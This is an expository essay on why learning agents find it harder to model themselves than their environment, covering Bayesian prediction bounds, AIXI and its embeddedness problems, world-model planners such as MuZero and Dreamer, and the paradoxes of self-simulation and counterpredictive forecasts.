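# Why learning agents find it harder to model themselves than to model their environment

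## What it means for an agent to predict the world and itself

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions, observes what follows, and uses those observations to choose better. Most learning agents depend on prediction. A delivery robot that can foresee a blocked corridor, for example, can take another route. Researchers in artificial intelligence and in the mathematics of induction have a well-developed theory of how an agent can learn to predict its surroundings. The theory of how it can learn to predict itself is much less settled. An agent often has reason to try, because what it will do next week affects what it should do today, and other agents may act on what they expect it to do. Work on this problem goes by several names, including self-modelling, self-prediction and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they model.

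An agent may have access to its own code and plans, but rarely to those of anything else, and it can make a prediction about its own behaviour come true by acting on it. It is therefore not obvious that an agent should find itself harder to model than its environment. To see why it might, it helps to start with how an agent predicts something other than itself.

### The loop of actions and percepts

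In the standard theory, an agent and an environment take turns. At each step the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and usually a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. For the delivery robot, an action might be a left turn, and the percept a camera image plus a point for each parcel delivered. The history is the record of actions and percepts so far. The agent's policy is a rule that takes the history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment is also a rule, which takes the history and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible percept.

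*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) sets up the problem this way and lets both rules depend on the whole history, so the setup covers worlds that never return to an earlier state and worlds that change because they contain other learners. The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, where later rewards count for less.

A world model is the agent's estimate of the environment's rule. It predicts the next percept from the history and a given action. The agent's planner supplies candidate actions one at a time and compares the predicted results, so the world model does not need to represent which action the agent will choose.

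### Learning by mixing hypotheses

The agent starts without knowing the environment's rule. A Bayesian learner handles this with a hypothesis class, a list of possible worlds, and gives each one a prior weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Leave actions aside for a moment and take a predictor that only watches a sequence of symbols. If hypothesis ν gives the sequence x the probability ν(x) and has prior weight w(ν), the learner's own probability for x is the weighted average

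ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

which is known as a Bayesian mixture. After each new symbol the learner multiplies every weight by the probability which that hypothesis had given to the symbol, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1. Hypotheses that predicted well gain influence.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a coin that lands heads either one time in three or two times in three. Without further knowledge, each hypothesis gets weight 1/2, so the predicted probability of heads on the first toss is 1/2. If the coin lands heads, the weight of the two-in-three hypothesis rises to 2/3, and the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 5/9.

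Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the usual measure of how good such predictions are. For a single step, it is the average, under the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predicted one. It is zero when the two agree, and with natural logarithms it is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the central guarantee that if the true process has prior weight w, the total expected relative entropy over all steps is at most ln(1/w).

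To prove this, note that the mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w times the true probability μ(x). So ξ(x) is at least w · μ(x) for every sequence x. Dividing and taking logarithms gives ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ ln(1/w). The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each conditional on what came before, so the logarithm on the left splits into a sum with one term per step. The expected value of that sum is the total relative entropy, which is therefore at most ln(1/w). This limit doesn't depend on the length of the sequence, so it holds however long the learner goes on.

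Suppose the true process starts with a prior weight of 2^-20, slightly less than one in a million. Then the total error over all time is at most 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9 nats. The same number limits the sum of the squared differences between predicted and true probabilities. The learner can therefore expect fewer than 1,400 steps on which its probability for some symbol is off by more than 0.1, however long it runs. Halving the prior weight adds only 0.69 nats to the limit. The guarantee does not determine when the errors occur, so a false hypothesis that agrees with the truth for a long time can still cause a late mistake.

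When the agent also chooses actions, the mixture is over environments, and the guarantee covers only the histories that the agent's own policy produces. A robot that never opens a certain door has no guarantee of correctly predicting what is behind it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that where one wrong action can permanently reduce future reward, a Bayesian agent avoids the actions it believes to be dangerous, and so may never discover that it was mistaken about them. Accurately predicting the results of the actions it takes therefore doesn't ensure that an agent chooses good ones.

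### Grain of truth

All of this requires w to be greater than zero. If the prior gives the true process no weight, ln(1/w) is infinite and there is no guarantee. The condition that the prior gives the true process positive probability is called a "grain of truth", a term from 1993 work by the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Machine learning researchers more often call it "realizability". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of the obstacles that agents inside their own world face, notes that the two terms are used differently: realizability is usually a technical convenience, whereas a grain of truth is technically demanding, since agents that learn about each other may be unable to assume it consistently.

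Suppose the coin is fair, but the learner still considers only the two biased hypotheses, so its hypotheses lack a grain of truth. Each head doubles the odds of the heads-heavy hypothesis and each tail halves them. With a fair coin, the surplus of heads over tails wanders arbitrarily far in both directions, so the learner swings forever between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other. While it is nearly certain of either, it loses about 0.06 nats per toss on average, and the total grows without limit. Demski and Garrabrant list such endless oscillation among the possible consequences of a missing grain of truth, along with badly calibrated probabilities and unreliable estimates of hidden causes.

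The damage is not always this bad. Demski and Garrabrant explain that even without a grain of truth, the learner's predictions never fall behind those of any hypothesis in its class by more than the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. This guarantee is only relative, so it means little if every hypothesis in the class is poor. Hutter also shows that if the true process lies outside the class but within a total relative entropy of c from some hypothesis with weight w, the limit on the error becomes ln(1/w) + c. This result doesn't apply to the fair coin, because its total relative entropy from either biased coin grows without bound as the tosses continue.

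### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI

One response to the condition is to make the hypothesis class enormous. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, proposed including every process that a computer program can generate. In his scheme, a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, is given coin flips as its program. A sequence's prior probability is the probability that the machine outputs it. A particular 20-bit program turns up with probability 2^-20, and each further bit halves the chance, so short programs carry more weight than long ones, but every computable process gets some weight.

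Under this Solomonoff prior, the weight of a process is roughly 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it (its Kolmogorov complexity). *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the limit on total squared error for any computable process as K × ln 2 plus a constant. The 13.9 nats above correspond to a world that takes 20 bits to describe. For a world that takes a million bits, the limit is about 693,000 nats, which is finite but far too large to be a useful guarantee for a learner that makes few predictions.

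The class is also so broad that no program can compute the mixture exactly. A program can approximate its values from below, but it has no general way to tell how close it is. Any real learner therefore uses an approximation, and even a small approximation error can greatly weaken the guarantee. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total relative entropy from the exact mixture, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture, is at most η. They prove that the limit on its error in a world of weight w gains a term proportional to η/w. For w = 2^-20 and η = 0.01 bits, their formula raises the limit from 13.9 nats to roughly 11,500. They also show that a term of this size is unavoidable in the worst case.

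The excess squared error is much smaller on average, only of the order of η when worlds are weighted by the prior. Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps to explain why language models, whose training minimises a similar measure of error, can do well on broad benchmarks and badly in rare settings. For the theory of agents, this means that an approximate learner may have a grain of truth and still predict poorly for a long time if the true process had a small prior weight.

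AIXI, the ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds the choice of actions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the main idea as replacing the known environment in the equations for optimal planning with a Solomonoff-type mixture. At each step, AIXI considers all programs that would have returned its actual percepts in response to its actual actions, weighting each by its length as before. It calculates the expected total future reward for each available action, assuming that it will also choose its later actions optimally, and takes the action with the highest total. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes the learning as elimination, since AIXI discards a program once it contradicts the history.

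AIXI is a definition, not a practical algorithm, but it remains a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. It is less clear how well AIXI would act than how well it would predict. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the existing optimality results for its actions assume realizability.

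AIXI, the best-known ideal of a predicting agent, also stands outside the world it predicts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist" and repeats a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but is not in the game. AIXI has no model of its own policy. It calculates its actions rather than assigning probabilities to them, and this is a harder computational problem than any world in its hypothesis class poses.

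### Three things called self-modelling

Writers use "self" to mean at least three different things, and what such an agent would need to add depends on the meaning.

An agent can model its body. The delivery robot may learn how far its arm reaches and how fast its battery drains. This is knowledge about which percepts follow which actions, so it fits into an ordinary world model, and the Bayesian method treats the arm like any other object. AIXI could learn such facts too. The hardware that computes the agent's decisions is a different case. Demski and Garrabrant stress that an embedded agent is made of the same sort of parts as its surroundings, and that those parts can change. AIXI excludes this possibility because it treats its policy as something that no event in the environment can overwrite.

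An agent can also model its own future actions, which the world model left unspecified, by assigning probabilities to them. Meulemans and colleagues do this by letting each hypothesis describe a whole "universe", including the agent, so that the mixture gives a probability for the next action as well as the next percept. (They use "self-model" only for the part that predicts actions.) Mathematically, the actions are then more symbols in the sequence, and the limit of ln(1/w) applies as before. But w is now the prior weight of a universe that contains the agent's true policy, so the grain of truth has to cover the agent as well as its surroundings. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) lists the general connection between the grain of truth problem and self-prediction as a topic for further study.

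Finally, an agent can model its own predictions. The robot might estimate what probability it will give tomorrow to a blocked corridor, or what forecast it is about to send to the other robots in the building. This is separate from predicting its actions, because the robot may be sure of either its future actions or its future beliefs while unsure of the other. For example, it may be sure that it will inspect the corridor in the morning but have no idea what it will believe afterwards.

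Four difficulties can arise when a model has to include the agent that uses it. A full description of the agent may be too large to fit inside the agent. An agent that simulates itself to find out what it will do may also have to simulate that simulation, and so on without end. A forecast may make itself wrong by changing the outcome it predicts. And the agent may lie outside its own hypothesis class, so that none of the hypotheses it considers describes it correctly, which is known as the grain of truth problem. When a forecast affects its own outcome, a natural approach is to look for a fixed point, a prediction that remains correct after its effects have played out.

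## Planning agents with a learned world model

A planning agent must account for its own future actions, but it does not have to predict them, because its planner supplies each candidate action to the world model. The world model only has to learn how the environment responds to those actions, a task well suited to probabilistic methods.

Each step supplies one training example. If the delivery robot turns left and its camera shows a blocked corridor, the history and the left turn are the input, and the image is the output to predict. A Bayesian learner reweights its hypotheses by how well they predicted the image. The left turn changes no weights, because every hypothesis takes it as given. The robot therefore learns the same thing about the corridor whether it turned left because of planning, chance or a software fault. Its hypothesis class has to include the truth about the building, but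 not about how the robot chooses its actions.

### One planning cycle

DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, is a well-known planner of this kind. It learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without access to their rules, using three neural networks. The first condenses recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the current situation. The second, the world model, takes a hidden state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. It predicts only what matters for planning, not the whole image. The third estimates the total future reward from a hidden state and gives each available action a probability, which guides the search.

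At each move, MuZero encodes the current situation and follows a simulated path from it. At every point on the path, the search picks an action that has done well so far, or one that looks promising and has rarely been tried. When it picks an action it has not yet tried at that point, the second network predicts the result and the third estimates the reward still to come. The search adds this estimate to the predicted rewards along the path and updates the average score of each action on it. It follows 50 such paths per move in the Atari games and 800 in the board games. MuZero then chooses an action based on how often the search tried each one, observes the actual result and starts again. All three networks later train on the record of play.

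Dreamer, a family of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, does most of this work during training. Each imagined sequence starts from a real situation. A policy network called the actor selects an action, the world model generates a possible next state and reward, and the two alternate for about 15 steps. Another network estimates the reward beyond that point. Training then makes the actor more likely to select actions with better imagined results. In the real environment, the agent simply runs the actor.

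Both designs contain something that resembles self-prediction. MuZero's third network learns to match the choices that the search makes. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, presents an agent that learns to predict its own policy, and describes MuZero as consolidating planning into a learned policy. But the probabilities that MuZero's network outputs only guide the search, which can still select a different action, and the world model doesn't use them. The estimates of future reward depend on how the agent will behave later, but the network learns each one as a single number, without any description of that behaviour. Dreamer generates imagined actions by running the actor itself rather than predicting what it would do. This takes little computation because the actor doesn't plan. An actor that used the world model to plan before every action would have to plan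 again at every imagined step.

Agents of this type became much more general in 2025. The third version of Dreamer, which appeared in *Nature* that year, learned more than 150 tasks with a single set of settings and collected diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. Dreamer 4 then learned to collect diamonds only from recorded play, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned first from over a million hours of internet video, which carries no record of actions, and then needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to learn how actions change a scene. Robot arms using it could pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had supplied no training data. Its planner compared the predicted results of candidate actions with a picture of the goal. All three systems have world models that take the action as an input.

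### Maximising over actions, averaging over percepts

AIXI goes through the same cycle without approximation. Its planning equation alternates between two operations, a maximum over the agent's actions and a weighted average over the environment's percepts. For a plan of two steps, the value is

max over a₁ of Σ ξ(e₁ | a₁) · [ r₁ + max over a₂ of Σ ξ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · r₂ ],

where ξ is the mixture over environments, a₁ and a₂ are actions, e₁ and e₂ are percepts, and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that those percepts contain. Each sum runs over the possible percepts. Longer plans nest more pairs of the same kind, as in the general formula that Wyeth and Hutter give.

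Suppose the delivery robot can choose between two corridors. The long one is always clear and earns 8 points. The short one is clear with probability 0.7 and then earns 10 points. If it is blocked, the robot can turn back for 4 points or wait for 1 point. The calculation starts with this last decision. Turning back is better, so the short corridor has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 points. That is more than the long corridor's 8, so the robot takes the short one.

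The robot can learn the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 from experience. But it assumes that it will turn back at an obstacle, because of the second maximum in the formula, and no observation can correct this assumption. If a fault makes the robot wait at every obstacle, the short corridor is worth only 7.3, and the robot should have taken the long one. The world model can learn that the wheels don't respond when the robot orders a turn, since that is a fact about what follows from the order, but it can't represent a fault in the choice itself.

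In AIXI's case the assumption is true by definition. At the later step, AIXI performs the same calculation with the same beliefs, updated on what it has seen, so it chooses what it had planned to choose. This holds as long as nothing interferes with the calculation.

The maximisation also takes a lot of computation. With 4 actions, 10 possible percepts and 5 steps, a full plan has 40^5 branches, or about 100 million. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) therefore replaces the maximisation with a tree search that samples some of the branches. A separate method learns the environment by mixing many models, each of which uses a limited stretch of recent history. The approximation, like AIXI, keeps learning separate from planning.

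### Whether a capable agent needs a world model

Some agents learn a policy directly and have no separate world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that even such an agent must have learned a world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. The result applies to fully observable environments with finitely many states, where every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy could reach.

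The proof recovers the world model by offering the agent choices. To find out how often a push opens a certain door, a researcher can set a goal that the agent may meet in either of two ways, by committing itself to "at most 30 successes in 100 pushes" or to "more than 30". A competent agent commits itself to the likelier of the two. Repeating the test with other numbers shows where the agent switches, and that point reveals the probability implicit in its policy. If the true probability of a transition is P, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

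√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability 1/2 and an agent that reaches 90% of the best possible success rate, the limit on the error is about 0.105 for goals of up to 51 sub-goals and 0.033 for up to 501. An agent that reaches only 10% of the best possible rate on the longer goals still has a limit of 0.1, so even modest success at long tasks requires a good model. The model can still miss rare events, however. For a transition with probability 0.001, the 90% agent's limit on the longer goals is about 0.002, which is twice the probability.

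Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They also proved that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a world model. Some policies are optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so no one could infer the probabilities from those policies.

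Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, obtained similar results under weaker assumptions. The agent may choose at random, it only has to do well on average, and it may see only part of the environment's state. Its task is to bet on whether a given event will follow a given sequence of actions. If the event has a probability of 0.8 and the agent bets the wrong way with probability w, its chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.6w, a relative loss of 0.75w. An average relative loss of 5% on such bets means the agent bets the wrong way about 7% of the time. Single bets show only whether a probability is above or below one half, so Nayebi adds bets against lotteries with known odds to recover the probability itself. Nayebi also shows that an agent whose memory does not distinguish two histories that call for opposite, confident bets will lose performance on at least one of them.

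These bets avoid the features that make self-prediction hard. The environment carries out the given actions, so the agent never has to predict its own actions, and the bet has no effect on the outcome. Nayebi also observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. Success at ordinary tasks is therefore evidence of a world model, but these theorems give no reason to expect that the agent also models its own policy.

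Both results descend from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their proof covers only some regulators. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for all regulators in a deterministic setting, but with a weaker notion of a model. It defines a good regulator as one that can keep itself and its environment within a set of acceptable joint states. Given a group of acceptable joint states that the two never leave once inside, an observer can interpret each internal state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that group. These beliefs change consistently as sensor readings arrive.

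The model may be trivial, as it is for a doorstop, which regulates the position of a door but has only one internal state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is about agents that can pursue many multi-step goals, so the doorstop, which serves a single goal, is not a counterexample.

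### Modelling the body

The theorem of Virgo and colleagues also covers systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal that keeps its temperature steady, and even then the model is of the environment. A robot that has to walk or reach for things needs a model of its body, but it can learn this the same way it learns about everything else.

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that started without a model of how its parts fitted together. It generated several candidate models of its body, made the movement for which their predictions differed most, and favoured the models that best predicted its sensor readings. It then used the best model to plan a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model and found a different gait.

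A robot's model of its own leg is a self-model, but it doesn't lead to a regress. How far the leg swings depends on the motor command, the joint and the floor, not on the robot's forecast of the swing. The model also doesn't have to include the program that builds it, so it can be much smaller than the robot's whole control system.

An action-conditioned model also helps an agent separate the changes it causes from those that would have happened anyway. When the delivery robot turns its camera, the whole image shifts, and a person walking past moves across it too. The robot can predict the image both with and without the turn, and the difference between the two predictions is the turn's expected effect. Any movement this effect does not account for, such as the person's, has some other cause. Physiologists describe a similar mechanism in animals, in which the brain uses a copy of a motor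 command, an "efference copy", to predict the sensations the movement will produce. The command comes before the prediction, so neither the animal nor the robot has to predict the command.

### AIXI and its own destruction

The approach is harder to apply to the part of the body that does the planning. If a falling weight crushes the robot's computer, there will be no later percepts to predict or choices to maximise over. Critics of AIXI illustrate this by imagining that the agent drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen. They argue that AIXI would not foresee the result, because nothing in its experience favours a hypothesis in which its percepts stop over simpler ones in which they continue.

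AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs in its mixture stop producing output and no algorithm can identify and remove them all. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. They prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward for ever. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards are positive and seek it if they are all negative. This means that adding the same amount to every reward can change what the agent does, although normally it would make no difference.

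AIXI also has trouble learning how dangerous its environment is. Suppose each step carries a 10% risk of death, and AIXI compares this world with an otherwise identical one that is safe. Each step it survives multiplies the odds in favour of the safe world by 1/0.9, so 50 steps multiply them by about 194. If AIXI initially considered both worlds equally likely, it now gives the dangerous one a probability of about 0.5%, although the risk at the next step is still 10%. Only its own death would be evidence against the safe world, and AIXI cannot learn from that. The same problem affects any Bayesian agent whose only evidence about the risk is its own survival. Martin and colleagues add that the error arises only from risks the agent takes. If AIXI always stays away from a cliff, its percepts are the same whether the cliff is deadly or harmless, so its estimate of the danger does not change.

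The missing probability may not be best treated as a chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out that it may only reflect hypotheses that have failed to make a prediction, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of dying. In their example, an agent can earn 1 point per step safely, or try for 2 points per step with a probability of 1/2 each time that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. A reward at step t has weight 2^-t. If the missing probability contributes no value, always taking the risk is worth 2/3 and always playing safe is worth 1. If the agent instead rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, the calculation no longer includes the risk, and the dangerous policy is worth 2. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on how its designer interprets the missing probability.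 Wyeth and Hutter also show that a cautious rule for handling ignorance, the Choquet integral, yields AIXI's usual values, so an agent can be cautious here without treating the missing probability as death.

Defenders of AIXI reply that the end of its percepts needs no special treatment. AIXI already considers the computable hypothesis that it will see an unchanging blank image and receive the lowest possible reward, which has the same effect on its plans. They add that AIXI may not know about anvils before it meets one, but neither does a child, and engineers could teach it by lowering its reward whenever it comes close to harming itself. AIXI can also treat damage that alters its actions in a computable way, such as making the right arm move in place of the left, as another possible environment. Critics answer that people also rely on pain, and that people who cannot feel it injure themselves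 badly. The defence is convincing for damage that AIXI can observe and survive, but weaker for damage to the hardware that computes its choices, because no hypothesis in AIXI's class describes that hardware as the source of its actions.

### An agent that models its own hardware

Paul Christiano's *AIXI and Existential Despair* raises nearly the opposite worry, that a physical approximation of AIXI might model its own hardware and conclude that its choices have no effect. He imagines the agent on a computer in an indestructible box, with one wire in and one wire out, in a universe with simple laws. One hypothesis the agent might consider is that its outputs set the signal on the outgoing wire and physics determines everything else. Another is that physics determines that signal too, and its outputs do nothing. Both hypotheses predict the agent's percepts perfectly, because the computer does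 put the agent's outputs on the wire. But the physics-only hypothesis is shorter, by around 10,000 bits in Christiano's estimate, because it doesn't have to specify where the outputs enter the world. The prior therefore favours it by a factor of about 2^10,000.

If the agent's outputs do nothing, all actions are equally good, so the physics-only hypothesis doesn't affect which one the agent chooses. But many strange hypotheses still outweigh the sensible one, in which the outputs control the wire, because they are shorter. In one, the outputs do nothing except that a particular string of 19 bits brings a large reward. If this exception adds 100 bits to the physics-only program, the strange hypothesis outweighs the sensible one by a factor of about 2^9,900. The agent would try the string, receive nothing unusual and move on to the next such hypothesis.

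One objection is that every hypothesis in which a string brings a reward has a similar counterpart in which it brings a loss, so the two cancel. Christiano thinks it extremely unlikely that all such pairs would cancel, and the definition of AIXI doesn't ensure that the paired programs have the same length.

A stronger objection is that AIXI itself cannot use the physics-only hypothesis. AIXI's actions are not computable, so no program in its class can reproduce them in general, while a hypothesis that takes the actions as input doesn't need to. But Christiano's argument concerns a physical approximation of AIXI, whose actions are computable. This agent couldn't completely simulate its own computer either, but people cannot simulate their brains and many still believe that physics governs their behaviour. Christiano accepts that being unable to check the physics-only hypothesis in detail might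 protect an approximate agent, but he considers this protection fragile because a better method of inference, or a view of its own circuits, could remove it.

Another reply in the discussion of *AIXI and Existential Despair* is that engineers could teach a modified AIXI to avoid the anvil. Ordinary AIXI takes the actions in its history as given. If engineers tamper with its processor and make it choose badly for an hour, it later reasons as though someone else had chosen those actions, and it learns nothing about the processor. The modified agent ignores the recorded actions. It uses its percepts to recompute what it would have chosen at each earlier step and to observe what its body did, for example through a camera. A mismatch between the two is evidence about the environment, which now includes the effects of the tampering.

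If the tampering follows a computable rule, the modified agent provably obtains the same expected reward as ordinary AIXI would in a world whose laws include that tampering. It needs about t times as much computation at step t, because it has to reconstruct all its earlier choices. The argument that it would avoid the anvil is informal. After some harmless and reversible tampering, the agent should infer that crushing its processor would interfere with it permanently, which would give it a reason to stay away from the anvil.

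Even this agent has no model of how it chooses. It computes its choice and learns what happens between the choice and the effect, much as the delivery robot can learn that its wheels do not respond. It can model damage to its hardware this way, but not an improvement such as a faster processor, which would let an approximate version of the agent make different and better choices. To predict those choices in detail, the agent would have to do the same calculations on its current, slower processor.

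## An agent that tries to simulate itself

An agent could try to predict its choice by running its own program in advance. If the program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, a complete simulation gives the right answer. Engineers often test a robot's software this way before deploying the robot. The method fails when the robot has to finish the simulation before it can choose.

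### Why the simulation never ends

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a junction. Its program first simulates a full run of itself on the current input to predict which way it will turn, and then uses the prediction to choose. The simulated run has the same program and input, so it also starts by simulating a full run, and so on. None of these runs ever reaches the step where it chooses.

To make this exact, suppose that a run ends after T steps. It contains a complete run, which also takes T steps, and at least one further step to use the answer. Therefore

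T ≥ T + 1,

which is false for every finite number, so the run cannot end. A faster processor doesn't help, because T counts steps and not seconds.

Two agents can produce the same regress. *Embedded World-Models*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's version of part of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, notes that if each agent runs the other's program to see what it will do, the result is an infinite loop.

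The proof applies only when the simulated run faces the same problem as the real one. A robot with five decisions left can simulate itself with four left, because each nested simulation has one decision fewer and the chain stops at zero. AIXI's planning equation is nested in the same way. In both cases the chain is finite, but the number of branches grows rapidly with each additional decision.

An engineer can also stop the regress by limiting its depth, so that the innermost run follows a fixed rule such as "turn left" instead of simulating anything. But a robot that simulates three levels deep is simulating a robot that simulates only two, which is a different program. The forecast is right if the two programs happen to make the same choice, but the depth limit doesn't ensure that they do.

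### The contrary agent

Now suppose a separate computer forecasts the robot's next turn and displays the forecast on a screen. The robot reads the forecast and turns the opposite way, so no definite forecast that the computer displays can be correct.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the case to two equations. If P is the forecast and A the action, a correct forecast requires P = A, but the robot's rule is A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution. The robot doesn't need intelligence or free will for this, since a simple circuit that reverses its input would do. In a similar example from MIRI, someone maps the route of an unfinished road, and the builders look at the map and build the road somewhere else.

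More knowledge or computing power would not help the forecaster. Rummens and Cuypers give it perfect information about the present and unlimited capacity to calculate. They also suppose that it gives a default forecast, say "left", whenever it can't find a correct one. The forecaster can then calculate that it will display "left" and that the robot will turn right, but it can't display this prediction about the robot without making it false.

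An observer outside the universe would not have this difficulty. Its forecast has no effect on the robot, so it can always set the forecast equal to A. For a forecaster inside the universe, the laws of nature already determine both P and A, and requiring them to be equal adds a condition that may not hold. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that determinism guarantees that events can be predicted from outside the universe, but not from within it.

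Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this paradox. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* asks what would happen if Pierre-Simon Laplace's imagined intelligence, which knows the position and momentum of every particle, had to reveal its forecast to such a device. Izolda Takács argues that the paradox makes determinism itself contradictory and rules out any omniscient predictor. These conclusions go too far, because the robot's behaviour is fully determined throughout, and even the forecaster at the scene can predict it correctly as long as it keeps the forecast from the robot.

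Some philosophers in the 1960s thought the outcome depended on speed, because a very fast forecaster might keep revising its forecast until the robot had no time left to react to the last one. Rummens and Cuypers reply that waiting until the robot can no longer change course hardly counts as prediction, so they require the forecast by a fixed deadline that leaves the robot enough time to respond.

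They also claim that there will generally be no correct forecast when an action depends on the forecast, but counting the possible responses suggests otherwise. With two possible turns, the robot can respond to forecasts in four ways: always turn left, always turn right, do what the forecast says, or do the opposite. Only the last rules out a correct forecast. With ten possible actions, about 35% of all response rules have no correct forecast, and the share never rises above about 37% however many actions there are. This count treats all rules as equally common, which they may not be, but it shows that a forecast's effect on the action doesn't by itself make correct forecasts rare. A forecaster that is allowed to give probabilities has further options, which are studied as probabilistic fixed points.

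### A failure of computation and a failure of consistency

The self-simulating robot and the contrary one are easy to confuse, because both involve a forecast that refers to its own consequences. An obedient robot, which always does what the forecast says, helps show the difference. If another computer supplies the forecast, either "left" or "right" would be correct, because the robot will comply with either. But if the robot has to obtain the forecast by fully simulating itself, the calculation never ends, even though its intended behaviour is consistent.

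The contrary robot, by contrast, finishes every calculation. It reads a one-word forecast, reverses it and turns, all in a few steps. But no forecast shown on its screen can match what it does next. An unlimited computer would not change this, though hiding the screen would. Hiding the result would not help the self-simulating robot, because its simulation never finishes and so never produces one.

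The two failures can occur together. Suppose the contrary robot limits the depth of its self-simulation and then does the opposite of what the simulated robot does. With no simulation, it turns left. With one level, it predicts left and turns right; with two, it predicts right and turns left, and so on. Every version that simulates itself finishes the calculation but predicts its own action incorrectly.

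An agent that predicts its own action usually does so in order to plan, so it can rarely avoid seeing the forecast. Engineers could store the forecast in a part of memory that the planner never reads. This resembles what Karl Popper called a "one-way membrane", through which a predictor could learn about a system without disturbing it. Rummens and Cuypers argue that a perfect membrane is physically impossible but that an imperfect one is often enough. Astronomers, for example, can ignore the gravitational pull that their calculations exert on Jupiter. A forecast hidden from the planner could likewise be accurate, but the agent couldn't use it to decide anything.

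Even hiding the forecast may not be enough. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a contrary agent that never sees the forecast but has the same information and abilities as the forecaster, so it calculates the forecast itself and does the opposite. The planner in an agent that predicts itself is in a similar position because it can access much of what the hidden predictor uses. If the planner has to simulate a predictor that simulates the planner, the regress also returns.

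### Popper and MacKay

In *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), Popper tried to prove that a physical predictor cannot fully predict itself. Rummens and Cuypers summarise his three arguments, one of which is that a predictor can't completely describe its own act of describing. For example, if a robot logs everything it does, writing an entry is also something it does, so the log is always at least one entry behind. Another argument is that a predictor cannot contain enough information about itself to make an accurate forecast.

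The remaining argument uses Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent formal theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper suggests that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to determine if the information it has at that time is consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build the computer to reject such mathematical questions with an error message, which would be easy to predict. Their reply works against the claim that every predictor must fail. But this design makes the computer predictable by limiting what it can do, which is a real drawback for a general learning agent.

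Popper's later work also applies to what an agent will know. *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that he claimed in 1957 to have a proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He published it in 1982. Less formally, anyone who could fully predict next year's discoveries would already have made them. This limits how well a learner can predict the content of its future knowledge, but the learner can still form expectations about it.

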